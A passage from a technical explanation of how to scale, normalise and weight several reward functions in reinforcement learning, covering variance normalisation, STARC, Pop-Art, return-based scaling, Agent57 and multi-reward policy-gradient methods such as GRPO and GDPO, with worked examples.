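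With two modules and two actions, equal spreads mean equal average squared gaps, so neither module can have the larger gap in every visited state. This protects the agent against complete domination by a module with large units. However, one module may still determine the action in every state where the two prefer different actions, if the other module's largest gaps are in states where both prefer the same action.

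Equal influence is a reasonable aim for someone who doesn't know which theory is right, but a robot's designer usually knows whether fire matters more than dirt. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can't be unfair to a theory, and that a theory with low stakes should perhaps have little influence. The objection is stronger for modules. Scaling across states preserves the differences in stakes between one module's states but removes those between modules. In the dirt-and-fire example, making every fire 100 times worse would also multiply the fire module's spread by 100, so scaling would cancel the change and the robot would behave as before.

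### Which states and actions count

The spread also depends on actions that the agent never takes. Ecoffet and Lehman added a third option to the trolley problem, a "doomsday" action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. This action is never the best choice under either theory, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

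A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the agent has equal confidence in both theories and faces one decision, with X spread evenly between 1 and 10. Without the doomsday action, the utilitarian spread is about 2.6 and the deontological spread is 0.5. The agent diverts the trolley if (X − 1)/2.6 is above 1/0.5, or when X is above about 6.2. With the doomsday action, the spreads are about 140 and 4.5. X would then have to be above 32, so the agent never diverts the trolley.

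A designer could remove the doomsday action before calculating the spreads, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that even slight credence in a third theory that favours the action would bring it back. They also tested a method that gives each theory an equal budget of votes to use during an episode. The doomsday action didn't affect this method. However, when an episode contained only one decision, each theory used its whole budget regardless of the stakes, so the theory with the higher credence always won.

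The choice of states causes a different problem, because the spreads depend on which states the agent visits and also help determine the policy that chooses those visits. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a task in which this loop never settles. Two theories have equal credence and equal but opposite gaps in the first state. Action 0 leads to a state with higher stakes under theory 2. The variances become 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2, which gives theory 1 slightly more influence, so the agent switches to action 1. That leads to a state with higher stakes under theory 1, and the agent switches back. In their actual experiments, the variances settled.

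A designer can break the loop by measuring the scales once, under a fixed policy. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which trains a medical language model, estimates the mean and standard deviation of each reward from the model's answers before reinforcement learning begins, and uses these numbers throughout. MacAskill and colleagues also fix their distribution of options in advance, using the probabilities a person would assign before having any experience. They admit that this makes their method hard to apply, and regard the method as a standard for correct decisions rather than a practical procedure. Measuring under a fixed policy is practical, but the measurements may not cover states that the trained agent visits later. A designer can instead update the scales during training.

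Scaling also does not correct the overestimates that come from separate Q-learning. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's tasks, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. With ordinary Q-learning, the utilitarian values for lying were calculated as if the push would follow. The agent often lied and then did not push the man. This outcome was worse than the alternatives under both theories taken together, because the agent broke a rule and saved nobody. The problem did not occur when the values for each theory were learned with Sarsa.

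In a related objection, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can lead a person to make a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory they have any belief in. This can't happen to an agent that uses the same positive weights in every state and finds the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards, because a policy that was better for every module would have a higher sum. It can still happen to agents that rescale in each state or rely on overestimated Q-values.

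A collaborator of MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord writes in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that their search for a principled normalisation failed in a certain sense. Normalising by variance is a reasonable default when the designer has no information about the relative worth of the goals, but it can't supply that information.

### Standardising a reward function before comparing it

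Researchers who learn reward functions from data need to know how far a learned function is from the intended one. They can't just subtract one from the other, because functions with very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) developed *STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distance measures that standardise both functions before comparing them.

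The calculation begins by removing differences that don't affect how a reward function ranks policies, such as potential-based shaping. One way to do this is to choose any reference policy π and replace the reward for taking action a in state x with

E[r + γVπ(y)] − Vπ(x)

Here Vπ is the value of a state when the agent follows π, and E is the average over possible next states y. The result is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

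The next step is to divide these numbers by a measure of their overall size. Skalse and colleagues allow any norm, meaning a measure that is 0 only when all the numbers are 0, doubles when they all double, and is never larger for a sum than for its parts added together. One option is the return range:

max J(π) − min J(π)

where J(π) is the expected discounted return of policy π, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. The last step is to measure the distance between the two standardised functions. The distance is 0 exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order. Rewards of (10, 9) and (10, 0) for the same events therefore have a distance of 0 in a task that never ends.

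Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance between two reward functions limits the harm from optimising the wrong one. If an agent moves to a policy that is at least as good under the second function, its loss under the first is at most the distance multiplied by the first function's return range and a constant. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a large distance means a large loss is possible. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks, one STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

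The return range is a useful addition to the five measures above when combining modules. It depends on what each module could achieve rather than on the agent's current performance. Suppose the best policy for dirt would collect it on 60% of steps, the best policy for fire would put one out on 2%, and the worst policies would do neither. With the same discount factor, normalising by return range makes putting out one fire worth 30 pickups, compared with 50 when normalising by average reward. The designer has to find the best and worst policies for each module, for instance by training it once with its own rewards and once with their signs reversed. The range also depends on the environment, so the same reward functions would have different scales in a house with more fires.

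STARC does not determine which norm to use when combining rewards. Its proofs hold for any norm because all STARC measures agree up to constant factors, which don't affect whether a bound exists. But when an agent combines two modules, a constant factor can determine whether it puts out the fire or collects the dirt. Standardisation is also designed to remove the difference in strength between (10, 9) and (10, 0), which the designer may have used to express how important a goal is.

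### A procedure for choosing

1. Try to set the exchange rate directly. Ask how many pickups would justify leaving a fire to burn. If the answer is 20, use rewards of (20, 0) for fire and (1, 0) for dirt, and skip the remaining steps. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could also infer a common scale from the choices people make in example situations.
2. If there is no clear answer, decide what should be equal. Use the reward range if one event of each kind should count the same and there are no rare extreme rewards. Use the average return if equal percentage changes in each goal should matter equally. Use the spread of Q-values across states if the modules should have similar influence over choices. Avoid scaling within a state unless the stakes are about the same everywhere.
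3. Set the zero points before using averages, or if the agent obeys the module with the highest single Q-value. Check that the shift is safe if the task can end.
4. Choose the policy, states, actions and length of time step for the measurements, and use the same ones for every module.
5. Convert the result back into an exchange rate, such as "one fire is worth five pickups", and test it on a few concrete choices.
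6. Repeat the calculation with another reasonable set of data, for example without an action that the agent never takes. If important choices change, set the weight by judgement instead.
7. Fix the scales, and apply any deliberate multiplier afterwards.

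## Normalising while the agent is still learning

A designer can't always measure the size of each reward before training. In a new task, the designer may not know how much reward a good policy can collect, and the agent's rewards change as it improves. The designer can instead estimate the scales during training and normalise by those estimates. Normalising also helps in deep Q-learning, because a neural network learns badly when the numbers it has to predict are very large or very small.

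Normalisation can therefore keep the network's updates at a suitable size and set how much each goal counts when the agent chooses an action. A scale that changes during training helps control the updates, but it causes problems if it also changes how much the goals count relative to each other.

### Why a network needs targets of moderate size

When Q-values are stored in a table, multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every Q-value by 100 but doesn't otherwise change learning. With a neural network, it also changes how the network learns. The network's last layer calculates Wh(x) + c, where h(x) is the output of the earlier layers, W is a set of weights and c is a constant. The network learns by moving this output towards a target, which in Q-learning is the new estimate r + γ max Q(y, b).

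The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the prediction error and to the weight's effect on the output. If the targets double, the errors double, and so do the updates to W. This is appropriate because W has to be twice as large. But the earlier layers affect the output through W, so their updates double once because of the errors and again because of W. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that these updates quadruple needlessly. Very large updates can ruin predictions that were already good, but a step size small enough to prevent this makes learning slow wherever the targets are small.

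Many deep Q-networks use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. This removes much of the problem for a single Q-function. Adam helps less when one network learns several Q-functions, because the loss adds up their errors before Adam rescales the update, and the Q-function with the largest errors dominates the result.

### Why the scales drift

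As an agent improves, it collects more reward and finds new kinds of reward, so its Q-values grow. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) measured the training errors of Q-networks on Atari games. The errors differed by up to ten orders of magnitude between games, and within a game they could rise or fall substantially during training. *K-Score* (2026) notes that running estimates of a mean and standard deviation become a problem when the agent's changing policy changes the distribution of the rewards.

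When an agent has several reward functions, a drifting scale changes the relative weights of its goals. Suppose the designer of the robot that receives 1 for each pickup of dirt and 1 for each fire it puts out divides each reward by its current standard deviation. Early in training, the robot collects dirt on 5% of steps and puts out a fire on 1%. The standard deviations are about 0.22 and 0.10, so one fire is worth about two pickups. Later, the robot collects dirt on 50% of steps, the standard deviation for dirt rises to 0.5, and one fire is worth about five pickups. If the robot had to choose between one fire and three pickups, it would collect the dirt early in training and put out the fire later, even though the fires and the dirt are the same as before.

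Stored rewards can also have outdated scales. A deep Q-network trains on random samples of past steps from a replay memory. If the program divides the rewards before storing them, it records an early pickup as 1/0.22, or about 4.5, and a later one as 1/0.5, or 2, so the network learns from two different rewards for the same event. The program can avoid this by storing the original rewards and dividing them when it samples them. *Multi-Objective reward generalization* (2022), which applies deep Q-learning with several rewards to trading, rescales the sampled rewards using statistics of the whole replay memory.

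The value of the next state needs converting too. A deep Q-network usually takes this value from a target network, an older copy of itself that it replaces at intervals. If the old copy learned with a divisor of σ_old and the current divisor is σ_new, the correct target is

[r + γ σ_old max Q_old(y, b)] / σ_new

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, the old copy's highest value is 3, and the divisor has risen from 2 to 4. The old value equals 6 in the original units, so the target is (1 + 0.9 × 6)/4 = 1.6. Dividing only the reward would give 0.25 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.95, which is nearly twice as large.

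*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) presents MR.Q, a method that uses this conversion. The divisor is the average absolute reward in the replay memory. MR.Q updates it only when it replaces the target network, so the units stay constant between replacements. With the same settings in 118 environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, MR.Q was competitive with methods designed for each kind of task.

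### Reward clipping

The first deep Q-networks avoided drift with a fixed rule. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks on seven games with the same architecture and learning settings. Because scores differ greatly between games, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the errors and let them use the same learning rate for every game. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one.

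A later version limited rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect on large rewards. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that an agent then cannot tell a reward of 1 from one of 1,000, even if they come from very different game states. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points and eating a pellet earns far fewer, but both become 1, so the agent learns to collect as many rewards as possible, whatever their size.

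Clipping doesn't change the policy of a module whose rewards are 10 and 0, because any two values in the same order give the same policy in a task that never ends. With three values, it can change the policy. The module with rewards of (7, 1, 0) in the earlier example gave up several good events to reach the best one. Clipping changes its rewards to (1, 1, 0), so it gains nothing by waiting for the best event. Clipping also removes deliberate exaggeration. If a designer sets the reward for fire to 20 and the reward for dirt to 1, both become 1.

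Clipping does have practical advantages. The rule never changes, so stored rewards keep their meaning and single events always count equally. Schaul and colleagues report that clipping makes some games impossible to solve, including Bowling and Skiing, but that it generally works well across Atari because collecting many rewards is a sensible strategy in many of these games.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to remove clipping without losing stable learning. Their method, Pop-Art, adjusts the scale of the targets during training and corrects the network after each adjustment. The network produces a normalised output, g(x) = Wh(x) + c, and the actual prediction is σg(x) + μ. Each new target Y updates a running mean μ and a running mean square ν:

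μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

Here β sets how quickly the estimates follow recent targets. The network then learns to predict (Y − μ)/σ instead of Y.

Changing μ and σ would by itself change every prediction the network makes. Suppose the normalised output in some state is 1.5, with σ = 2 and μ = 10, so the prediction is 13. If σ rises to 4 and μ to 12, the prediction jumps to 18, though the agent has learned nothing new about that state. Pop-Art prevents this by changing the last layer at the same time:

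W_new = (σ/σ_new) W

c_new = (σc + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

The normalised output in the example becomes (2 × 1.5 + 10 − 12)/4 = 0.25, so the prediction is still 4 × 0.25 + 12 = 13.

Pop-Art updates the scale before the network learns from a new target, which protects the network from sudden large rewards. The target's normalised size can't exceed √[(1 − β)/β], however large the target is. This limit is about 100 when β = 0.0001.

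A small test showed why both parts matter. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained networks to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary ones, and every 1,000 examples they inserted the number 65,535. Without normalisation, the network needed such a small step size that it hardly improved between appearances of the large number. With rescaling but without correcting the last layer, it learned faster, but each appearance made its predictions for the smaller numbers worse. The full method performed much better than either.

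They then tested Double DQN, an improved deep Q-network, on 57 Atari games. Without clipping, the typical size of the gradients varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size was suitable. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art without clipping reduced it to less than two. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Measured relative to human play, the median difference in score was 0.4% in favour of Pop-Art, but the mean was 34%.

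These averages combine large gains and large losses, because removing the clipping changed what the agent was trying to do. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly for a large reward, but scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that the discount factor of 0.99 made the agent too short-sighted to learn the benefit of the safer strategy.

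Pop-Art does not always enable an agent to learn. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple game, with the rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. The learner was an actor-critic, which trains a policy alongside a value function, rather than a Q-learner. With the largest rewards, the average score over 12 runs was 0.996 with Pop-Art and 0.002 without it. With the smallest rewards, both versions stayed close to random play. A designer using very small rewards should therefore check that the agent is learning, even with normalisation.

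Pop-Art keeps σg(x) + μ in the original units, so an agent with several modules can add these values without drift in σ changing the relative weights of its goals. If the agent added the normalised outputs instead, the drift would change those weights. In the wolf example, the animal's safety gap is 0.8 near the wolf and its food gap is 0.5, so it flees. If the safety module's σ rose from 1 to 2 and the food module's σ stayed at 1, the normalised safety gap would fall to 0.4, and an animal that added normalised outputs would eat beside the wolf.

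### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues looked for a simpler method that needs no access to the network's weights and has no settings to tune. They divide each temporal-difference error, r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a), by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) E[G²]

R is the reward at a step and G is the discounted total of rewards from that step onwards. γ is normally constant, but it has a variance here because Schaul and colleagues count it as 0 on the last step of an episode. In a task that never ends, Var(γ) is 0 and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

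The additional term matters in tasks that end. Suppose every episode lasts 100 steps, each step brings a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0, so we can't divide by it. The returns still range from 1 at the last step to about 63 at the first, and the network has to learn to predict them. The formula gives a σ of about 4.1.

Schaul and colleagues derived the formula to approximate the size of the errors early in training. It uses statistics of the rewards and returns because errors measured directly shrink as the network improves, and dividing by them would keep enlarging whatever small errors remain, including random noise.

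A sudden large reward has to enter the statistics before the network learns from it, because otherwise the scaled error could be enormous. This is easy to get wrong in a large system where many copies of the agent feed one replay memory, so Schaul and colleagues also calculate the scale of the current training batch and divide by whichever scale is larger. A minimum divisor covers the period before the agent has received any reward.

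They tested the method with R2D2, a large-scale version of the deep Q-network, on 57 Atari games. For an agent with one Q-function, scaling made no meaningful difference, probably because Adam already adjusted for the scale. They then gave one network ten outputs, each for a different Q-function, with five learning from the original rewards and five from clipped rewards, and with discount factors from 0 to 1. Without scaling, the errors typically differed by a factor of about 100 between discount factors, and by even more between original and clipped rewards. Scaling each output's errors separately greatly improved the agent's scores. Without scaling, the ten-output agent scored about the same as one with a single Q-function. The experiment used only one run per game, but the difference across the 57 games was large.

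Pop-Art came close to return-based scaling on some overall measures in the ten-output test, but had a much lower median score. It was also unstable in Asterix, where the score counter returns to 0 at one million, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's estimates follow recent data, so they jumped, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling remained stable because it uses all the data since the start of training, but this also makes it slower to respond when the typical size of the rewards changes.

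Scaling the errors leaves the Q-values in their original units, so it doesn't directly change how the agent weighs its goals. But it does determine which Q-functions a shared network learns accurately. A module with small errors can end up with poor Q-values because the network's updates mostly reduce another module's larger errors.

### Separate networks in Agent57

Modules can also avoid competing for updates by using separate networks. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used this design for the first agent to exceed the standard human score on all 57 Atari games. The agent receives task rewards from the game and curiosity rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its predecessor learned Q-values for weighted sums of the two with one network, and often failed when the rewards differed in size, frequency or noise. Agent57 calculates

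Q(x, a) = Q_task(x, a) + β Q_curiosity(x, a)

where β is now the weight on curiosity. Each Q-function has its own network and learns from its own reward, but both use the action with the highest combined Q-value when they calculate their targets. They therefore avoid the overestimates of modules that each expect to be in control. Under simple gradient descent, the method has the same objective as learning from the combined reward. The practical difference is that each network, together with its optimiser, can adapt to the size of its own reward. A follow-up, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), explains that the separation stops the gradients of the two Q-functions from interfering with each other.

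Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested the idea in an empty 15 × 15 room containing one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent had to learn two policies at once: walking straight to the coin, which is best when β = 0, and avoiding the coin while visiting every other square, which is best when β is large. As the largest β increased, the agent with one network struggled to learn even to fetch the coin, while the agent with separate networks was much more robust. On ten difficult Atari games, removing this separation from Agent57 lowered its average score by more than 20%, with the score for each game capped at the human level.

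Separate networks let the agent learn accurate Q-values for any reasonable β, but β still determines how much weight curiosity gets. Agent57 learns policies for 32 combinations of β and γ and uses a simple trial-and-error method to choose among them according to the game score.

### Scaling in recent Q-function methods

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the original differences between rewards and divide by a running scale. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes SimbaV2, which learns a Q-function and a separate policy for continuous actions. Its Q-network predicts probabilities over a fixed range of returns, so the returns must fit within that range. SimbaV2 divides each reward by the running standard deviation of the returns or by the ratio of the highest return so far to the highest return the network can represent,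 whichever is larger. If the network can represent returns up to 5 and the highest return so far is 50, the divisor is at least 10.

SimbaV2 does not subtract the average reward, because doing so can change the best policy in tasks that end. It performed well on 57 simulated control tasks with the same settings. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) instead scales temporal-difference errors, for an agent that learns from each step as it happens.

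The scale of Q-values can also grow uncontrollably when a policy and a Q-function affect each other. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this in groups of agents learning from recorded data. Normalising only the policy's updates slowed the growth of the Q-values but did not stop it. Normalising the Q-function's updates as well kept the values stable, without changing the solution the Q-function was learning.

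The most relevant recent result for combining goals comes from *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026). Its policy balances high Q-values against another objective, so the size of the Q-values affects the balance. The paper compares three versions of the policy, all trained with the same Q-function. The first divides the Q-values by their average absolute size, the second leaves them unchanged, and the third divides them by the average absolute advantage. The advantage is the Q-value of the chosen action minus the value of the state. With one weight between the objectives for all ten tasks, the best average score was 29.5 for the first version, 24.5 for the second and 49.3 for the third. For the first two versions, the best weight varied by a factor of up to 100 between tasks.

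Like action gaps, advantages do not change when the designer shifts the rewards. This supports using the spread of Q-values across actions, rather than their overall size, when objectives compete.

### Normalising each reward or only the total

A designer who adds several rewards before learning can normalise each one first or normalise only their total. Most of the 2026 evidence on this choice comes from language models trained with policy-gradient methods, not Q-learning. Training makes each answer more or less likely directly, without a Q-function, according to how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same prompt.

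GRPO normalises only the total reward, so totals of 0 and 1 produce the same learning signals as totals of 0 and 2. *GDPO* computes a separate z-score for each reward and adds them, so the signals are −1 and 1 in the first case and −2 and 2 in the second, where the better answer succeeds at two goals instead of one. *GDPO* then normalises the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates.

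Converting each reward to z-scores separately can't preserve every difference between answers. Suppose one reward function scores three answers 1, 1 and 0, and another scores them 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the two sets of z-scores cancel exactly, although *GDPO* presents this as a case where its method would still produce a signal.

The experiments nevertheless favoured GDPO. In a tool-calling task, models received one reward for using the right format and another for calling the right functions with the right inputs. Over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. It used the correct format 76.3% of the time with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. A model with 3 billion parameters reached an accuracy of 39.2% with GRPO and 40.9% with GDPO. The smaller model never learned the format when the average total was subtracted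 without dividing by the standard deviation.

In mathematics, the model received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments it produces. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a difficult competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |

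GRPO shortened the answers but made them considerably less accurate, whereas GDPO shortened them more with almost no loss of accuracy. GDPO's advantage was smaller for larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other tests. The programming problems had three rewards, for passing tests, staying short and avoiding errors. Programs from the two methods passed about the same proportion of tests, but GDPO produced fewer long answers and fewer programs with errors.

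Separate normalisation did not make the designer's weights reliable. For a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the proportion of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Staying short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned to stay short first at almost any weight. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though it also raised the proportion of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

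Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extended the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They proved that training that normalises only the total reward can't distinguish answers whose rewards have the same sum. They consider this a loss of information, and their captions improved when they normalised each reward separately. But the loss is harmful only if the exchange rate between the rewards is wrong. A designer who has decided that one fire is worth twenty pickups wants the agent to treat the two as equally good.

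### Correlated rewards and hidden weights

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines how correlations between rewards affect the standard deviation of their total. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. When rewards rise and fall together, the total varies more, so GRPO divides by a larger number and makes smaller updates. When they conflict, it makes larger updates. Hu and colleagues regard this adjustment as useful, but a reward with large values can dominate it. In their example with three rewards, the third has a correlation of only 0.11 with the others, but its variance makes up 91% of the total's variance, so the 0.98 correlation between the other two hardly affects the result.

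CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation. It subtracts the average total as before, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, counting each reward's correlation with itself as 1. In the example, this sum is about 5.4, so the divisor is about 2.3 instead of 3.9. The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so the designer's weights on the rewards don't change.

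In a programming task with seven rewards, CorrGRPO had the highest average score at all four model sizes. With CorrGRPO, the largest model solved 24.1% of the test problems from the same source as its training data, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. CorrGRPO doesn't scale small differences between answers up to the size of large ones, so prompts whose answers are all about equally good have less influence on training. This may explain some of the improvement, whether or not the correlations matter. Without this scaling, multiplying every reward by 10 also makes CorrGRPO's training signals ten times larger.

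Normalising each reward separately changes the rewards' weights. Rewards with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, get weights of 10 and 2. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore object in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that GDPO "remains a form of implicit reward weighting". Their alternative, PRISM, learns a separate policy for each reward, plus one for bad answers in general, and combines the policies when the model generates text. The designer still has to choose weights but can change them after training, as with a modular Q-learner.

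The hidden weights also change as the model learns. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has mastered a goal, its answers differ on that reward only by chance, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation exaggerates these differences. Suppose a mastered reward gives four answers 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, while a new and harder one gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first answer is clearly the best, with a total of 1.90 against 1.00 for the second. But its z-scores of −1.41 and 1.73 add up to only 0.32, while the second answer's, 1.41 and −0.58, add up to 0.83. Training would therefore favour the second answer. Schaul and colleagues avoided amplifying the same kind of noise in Q-learning by not dividing by the measured errors.

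SAW gives more weight to rewards with a high standard deviation relative to their average. This ratio depends on the zero point, so when rewards can be negative, He and colleagues first subtract the lowest possible reward. In their tool-calling tests, SAW improved overall accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

The later papers also provide a check on GDPO, since all three compared it with GRPO. The table gives each paper's overall score.

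| Source | Task | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Programming | Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5B | 25.96 | 25.95 |
| | | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 35.59 | 35.40 |
| | | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 43.29 | 43.41 |
| | | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 47.28 | 48.88 |
| Liang and colleagues | Science questions | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 41.44 | 44.96 |
| | | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 63.18 | 63.30 |
| | | Qwen2.5, 3B | 68.71 | 68.01 |
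| He and colleagues | Tool calling | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 32.55 | 33.82 |
| | | Qwen2.5, 3B | 36.27 | 35.58 |

GDPO was ahead in five of the nine comparisons, and most of the differences were small. Each paper promoted a rival method, so there was little reason to tune GDPO carefully, but the results suggest that separate normalisation does not reliably improve performance. Its value depends on whether the original reward sizes were badly chosen.

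### Lessons for Q-learning

A Q-learner that divides all its rewards by the same number can still distinguish totals of 1 and 2, because the second remains twice as large as the first. GRPO fails to distinguish them because it calculates a new scale for each prompt, which is like scaling within a single state. A designer of a Q-learner can therefore normalise the total safely if the weights between the rewards are already right.

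Other lessons still apply. In a raw sum, the reward that varies most has the most influence, and normalising each reward separately replaces the designer's weights with 1/σ. If σ is estimated from recent experience, a goal can gain influence because the agent has mastered it and its reward has stopped varying. Setting a minimum value for σ limits this effect.

For a modular agent, the designer can avoid most of these problems by using different scales for learning and for choosing actions. Each module's network can use Pop-Art, with its own changing μᵢ and σᵢ, and the agent can take the action with the largest value of

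Σᵢ mᵢ [σᵢgᵢ(x, a) + μᵢ]/Sᵢ

The bracket converts the network's output gᵢ back to the original units. Sᵢ is a fixed scale chosen by one of the methods in the previous section, and mᵢ is any deliberate multiplier. When σᵢ changes, Pop-Art adjusts gᵢ to compensate, so the exchange rate between the goals stays the same. With return-based scaling, the network outputs Q-values in the original units, so the designer can divide them by Sᵢ directly.

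If the designer cannot choose the scales Sᵢ in advance, they can train the modules first, measure the scales under the resulting policy and then hold them constant. If the scales have to change during training, it is better to change them rarely and record the exchange rate each time, so that a sudden change in behaviour is easy to trace. Networks that share a target policy, as in Agent57, have to learn again after each change, as Sarsa modules do.

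## Exaggerating one reward on purpose

Normalising puts the modules' numbers on a common scale, but a designer may still want one goal to count for more than the others. If each module has its own Q-function, the designer can strengthen a goal without repeating any Q-learning. Humphrys used this procedure:

1. Give each module a reward of 1 for its good event and 0 otherwise, and learn each Q-function once.
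2. Choose a multiplier for each module and multiply all of that module's Q-values by it.
3. Run the competition between the modules again with the new Q-values.
4. Watch what the agent does, adjust the multipliers and return to step 2.

For the house robot, step 1 took 300,000 time steps. Testing new multipliers under W=Q then required no further learning, and neither would testing them with summed Q-values.

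### Why the designer can skip the Q-learning

Multiplying the finished Q-values of a separately trained module gives the same result as multiplying its rewards and training it again.

A designer can't exaggerate one reward after learning if the rewards were added together beforehand. Suppose a single Q-learner values action A at 5 and action B at 4, and the designer wants to triple the reward for dirt. If A's value is 1 from dirt and 4 from charging, and B's is 3 from dirt and 1 from charging, the new values should be 7 for A and 10 for B. If A's value is instead 4 from dirt and 1 from charging, and B's is 1 from dirt and 3 from charging, they should be 13 and 6. The stored totals are the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell from them which action is now better. Storing a separate value for each reward would help, but those values would still describe the policy that the agent learned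 with the old weights.

A designer can avoid retraining by training one policy to handle many reward weights. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), every simulated vehicle gets twelve random reward weights at the start of an episode, and its policy receives them as an extra input. The policy learns a range of driving styles, and the designer later picks one by setting the weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses the same method, with a collision weight between 0 and 3. The designer has to choose the weight ranges before training, and the policy may not behave sensibly outside them.

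### Why W-values need relearning

Under W-learning, the designer can't simply multiply the W-values by the same factor as the Q-values. A W-value is a module's loss when the current winner chooses the action, and a new multiplier may change the winner.

Suppose a robot's charging module leads in some state with a W-value of 0.3. Under its action, the dirt module loses 0.2 and the fire module loses 0.1. The designer doubles the dirt module's Q-values, which raises its loss to 0.4, so it takes the lead. But the fire module loses 0.9 under the dirt module's action, so the fire module takes over. The fire module then stays in the lead, because under its action the charging module loses 0.3 and the dirt module loses 0.1.

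Doubling the dirt module's stored W-value from 0.2 to 0.4 would have left that module in control. Strengthening one module instead gave control to another, and the designer could discover this only by running the competition to its end. Negotiated W-learning avoids this problem because it recalculates the losses at every step.

### How a goal's influence spreads

As a goal's multiplier rises, that goal determines the agent's action in more and more states. Suppose an agent sums the Q-values of two modules that disagree in three states. The action gap in each state is 0.4 for the opposing module, while the gaps for the module the designer wants to strengthen are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02.

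| Multiplier | State with a gap of 0.2 | State with a gap of 0.1 | State with a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2: loses | 0.1: loses | 0.02: loses |
| 3 | 0.6: wins | 0.3: loses | 0.06: loses |
| 5 | 1: wins | 0.5: wins | 0.1: loses |
| 25 | 5: wins | 2.5: wins | 0.5: wins |

The module wins the first of the three states when its multiplier passes 2, the second at 4 and the third at 20. The first is the state where it would lose the most reward if another module chose the action. In the third, the choice of action makes little difference to its reward.

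The thresholds are unevenly spaced, so a designer who raises the multiplier from 5 to 6 and then to 7 will see no change and may conclude that it no longer matters. Doubling the multiplier each time covers the range faster. The designer can then try smaller steps between the last setting that was too weak and the first that was strong enough.

Humphrys mapped a similar change in an earlier simulation, where an ant had to carry food to its nest and avoid a predator. The world was small enough to list the winner of every state. Two searches, one for good foragers and one for good avoiders of predators, produced these two ants:

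| | Forager: reward | Forager: states won | Avoider: reward | Avoider: states won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 1.62 | 49.27% | 1.65 | 35.22% |
| Nest module | 0.15 | 34.97% | 0.19 | 15.78% |
| Predator module | 0.17 | 15.75% | 1.23 | 49.01% |

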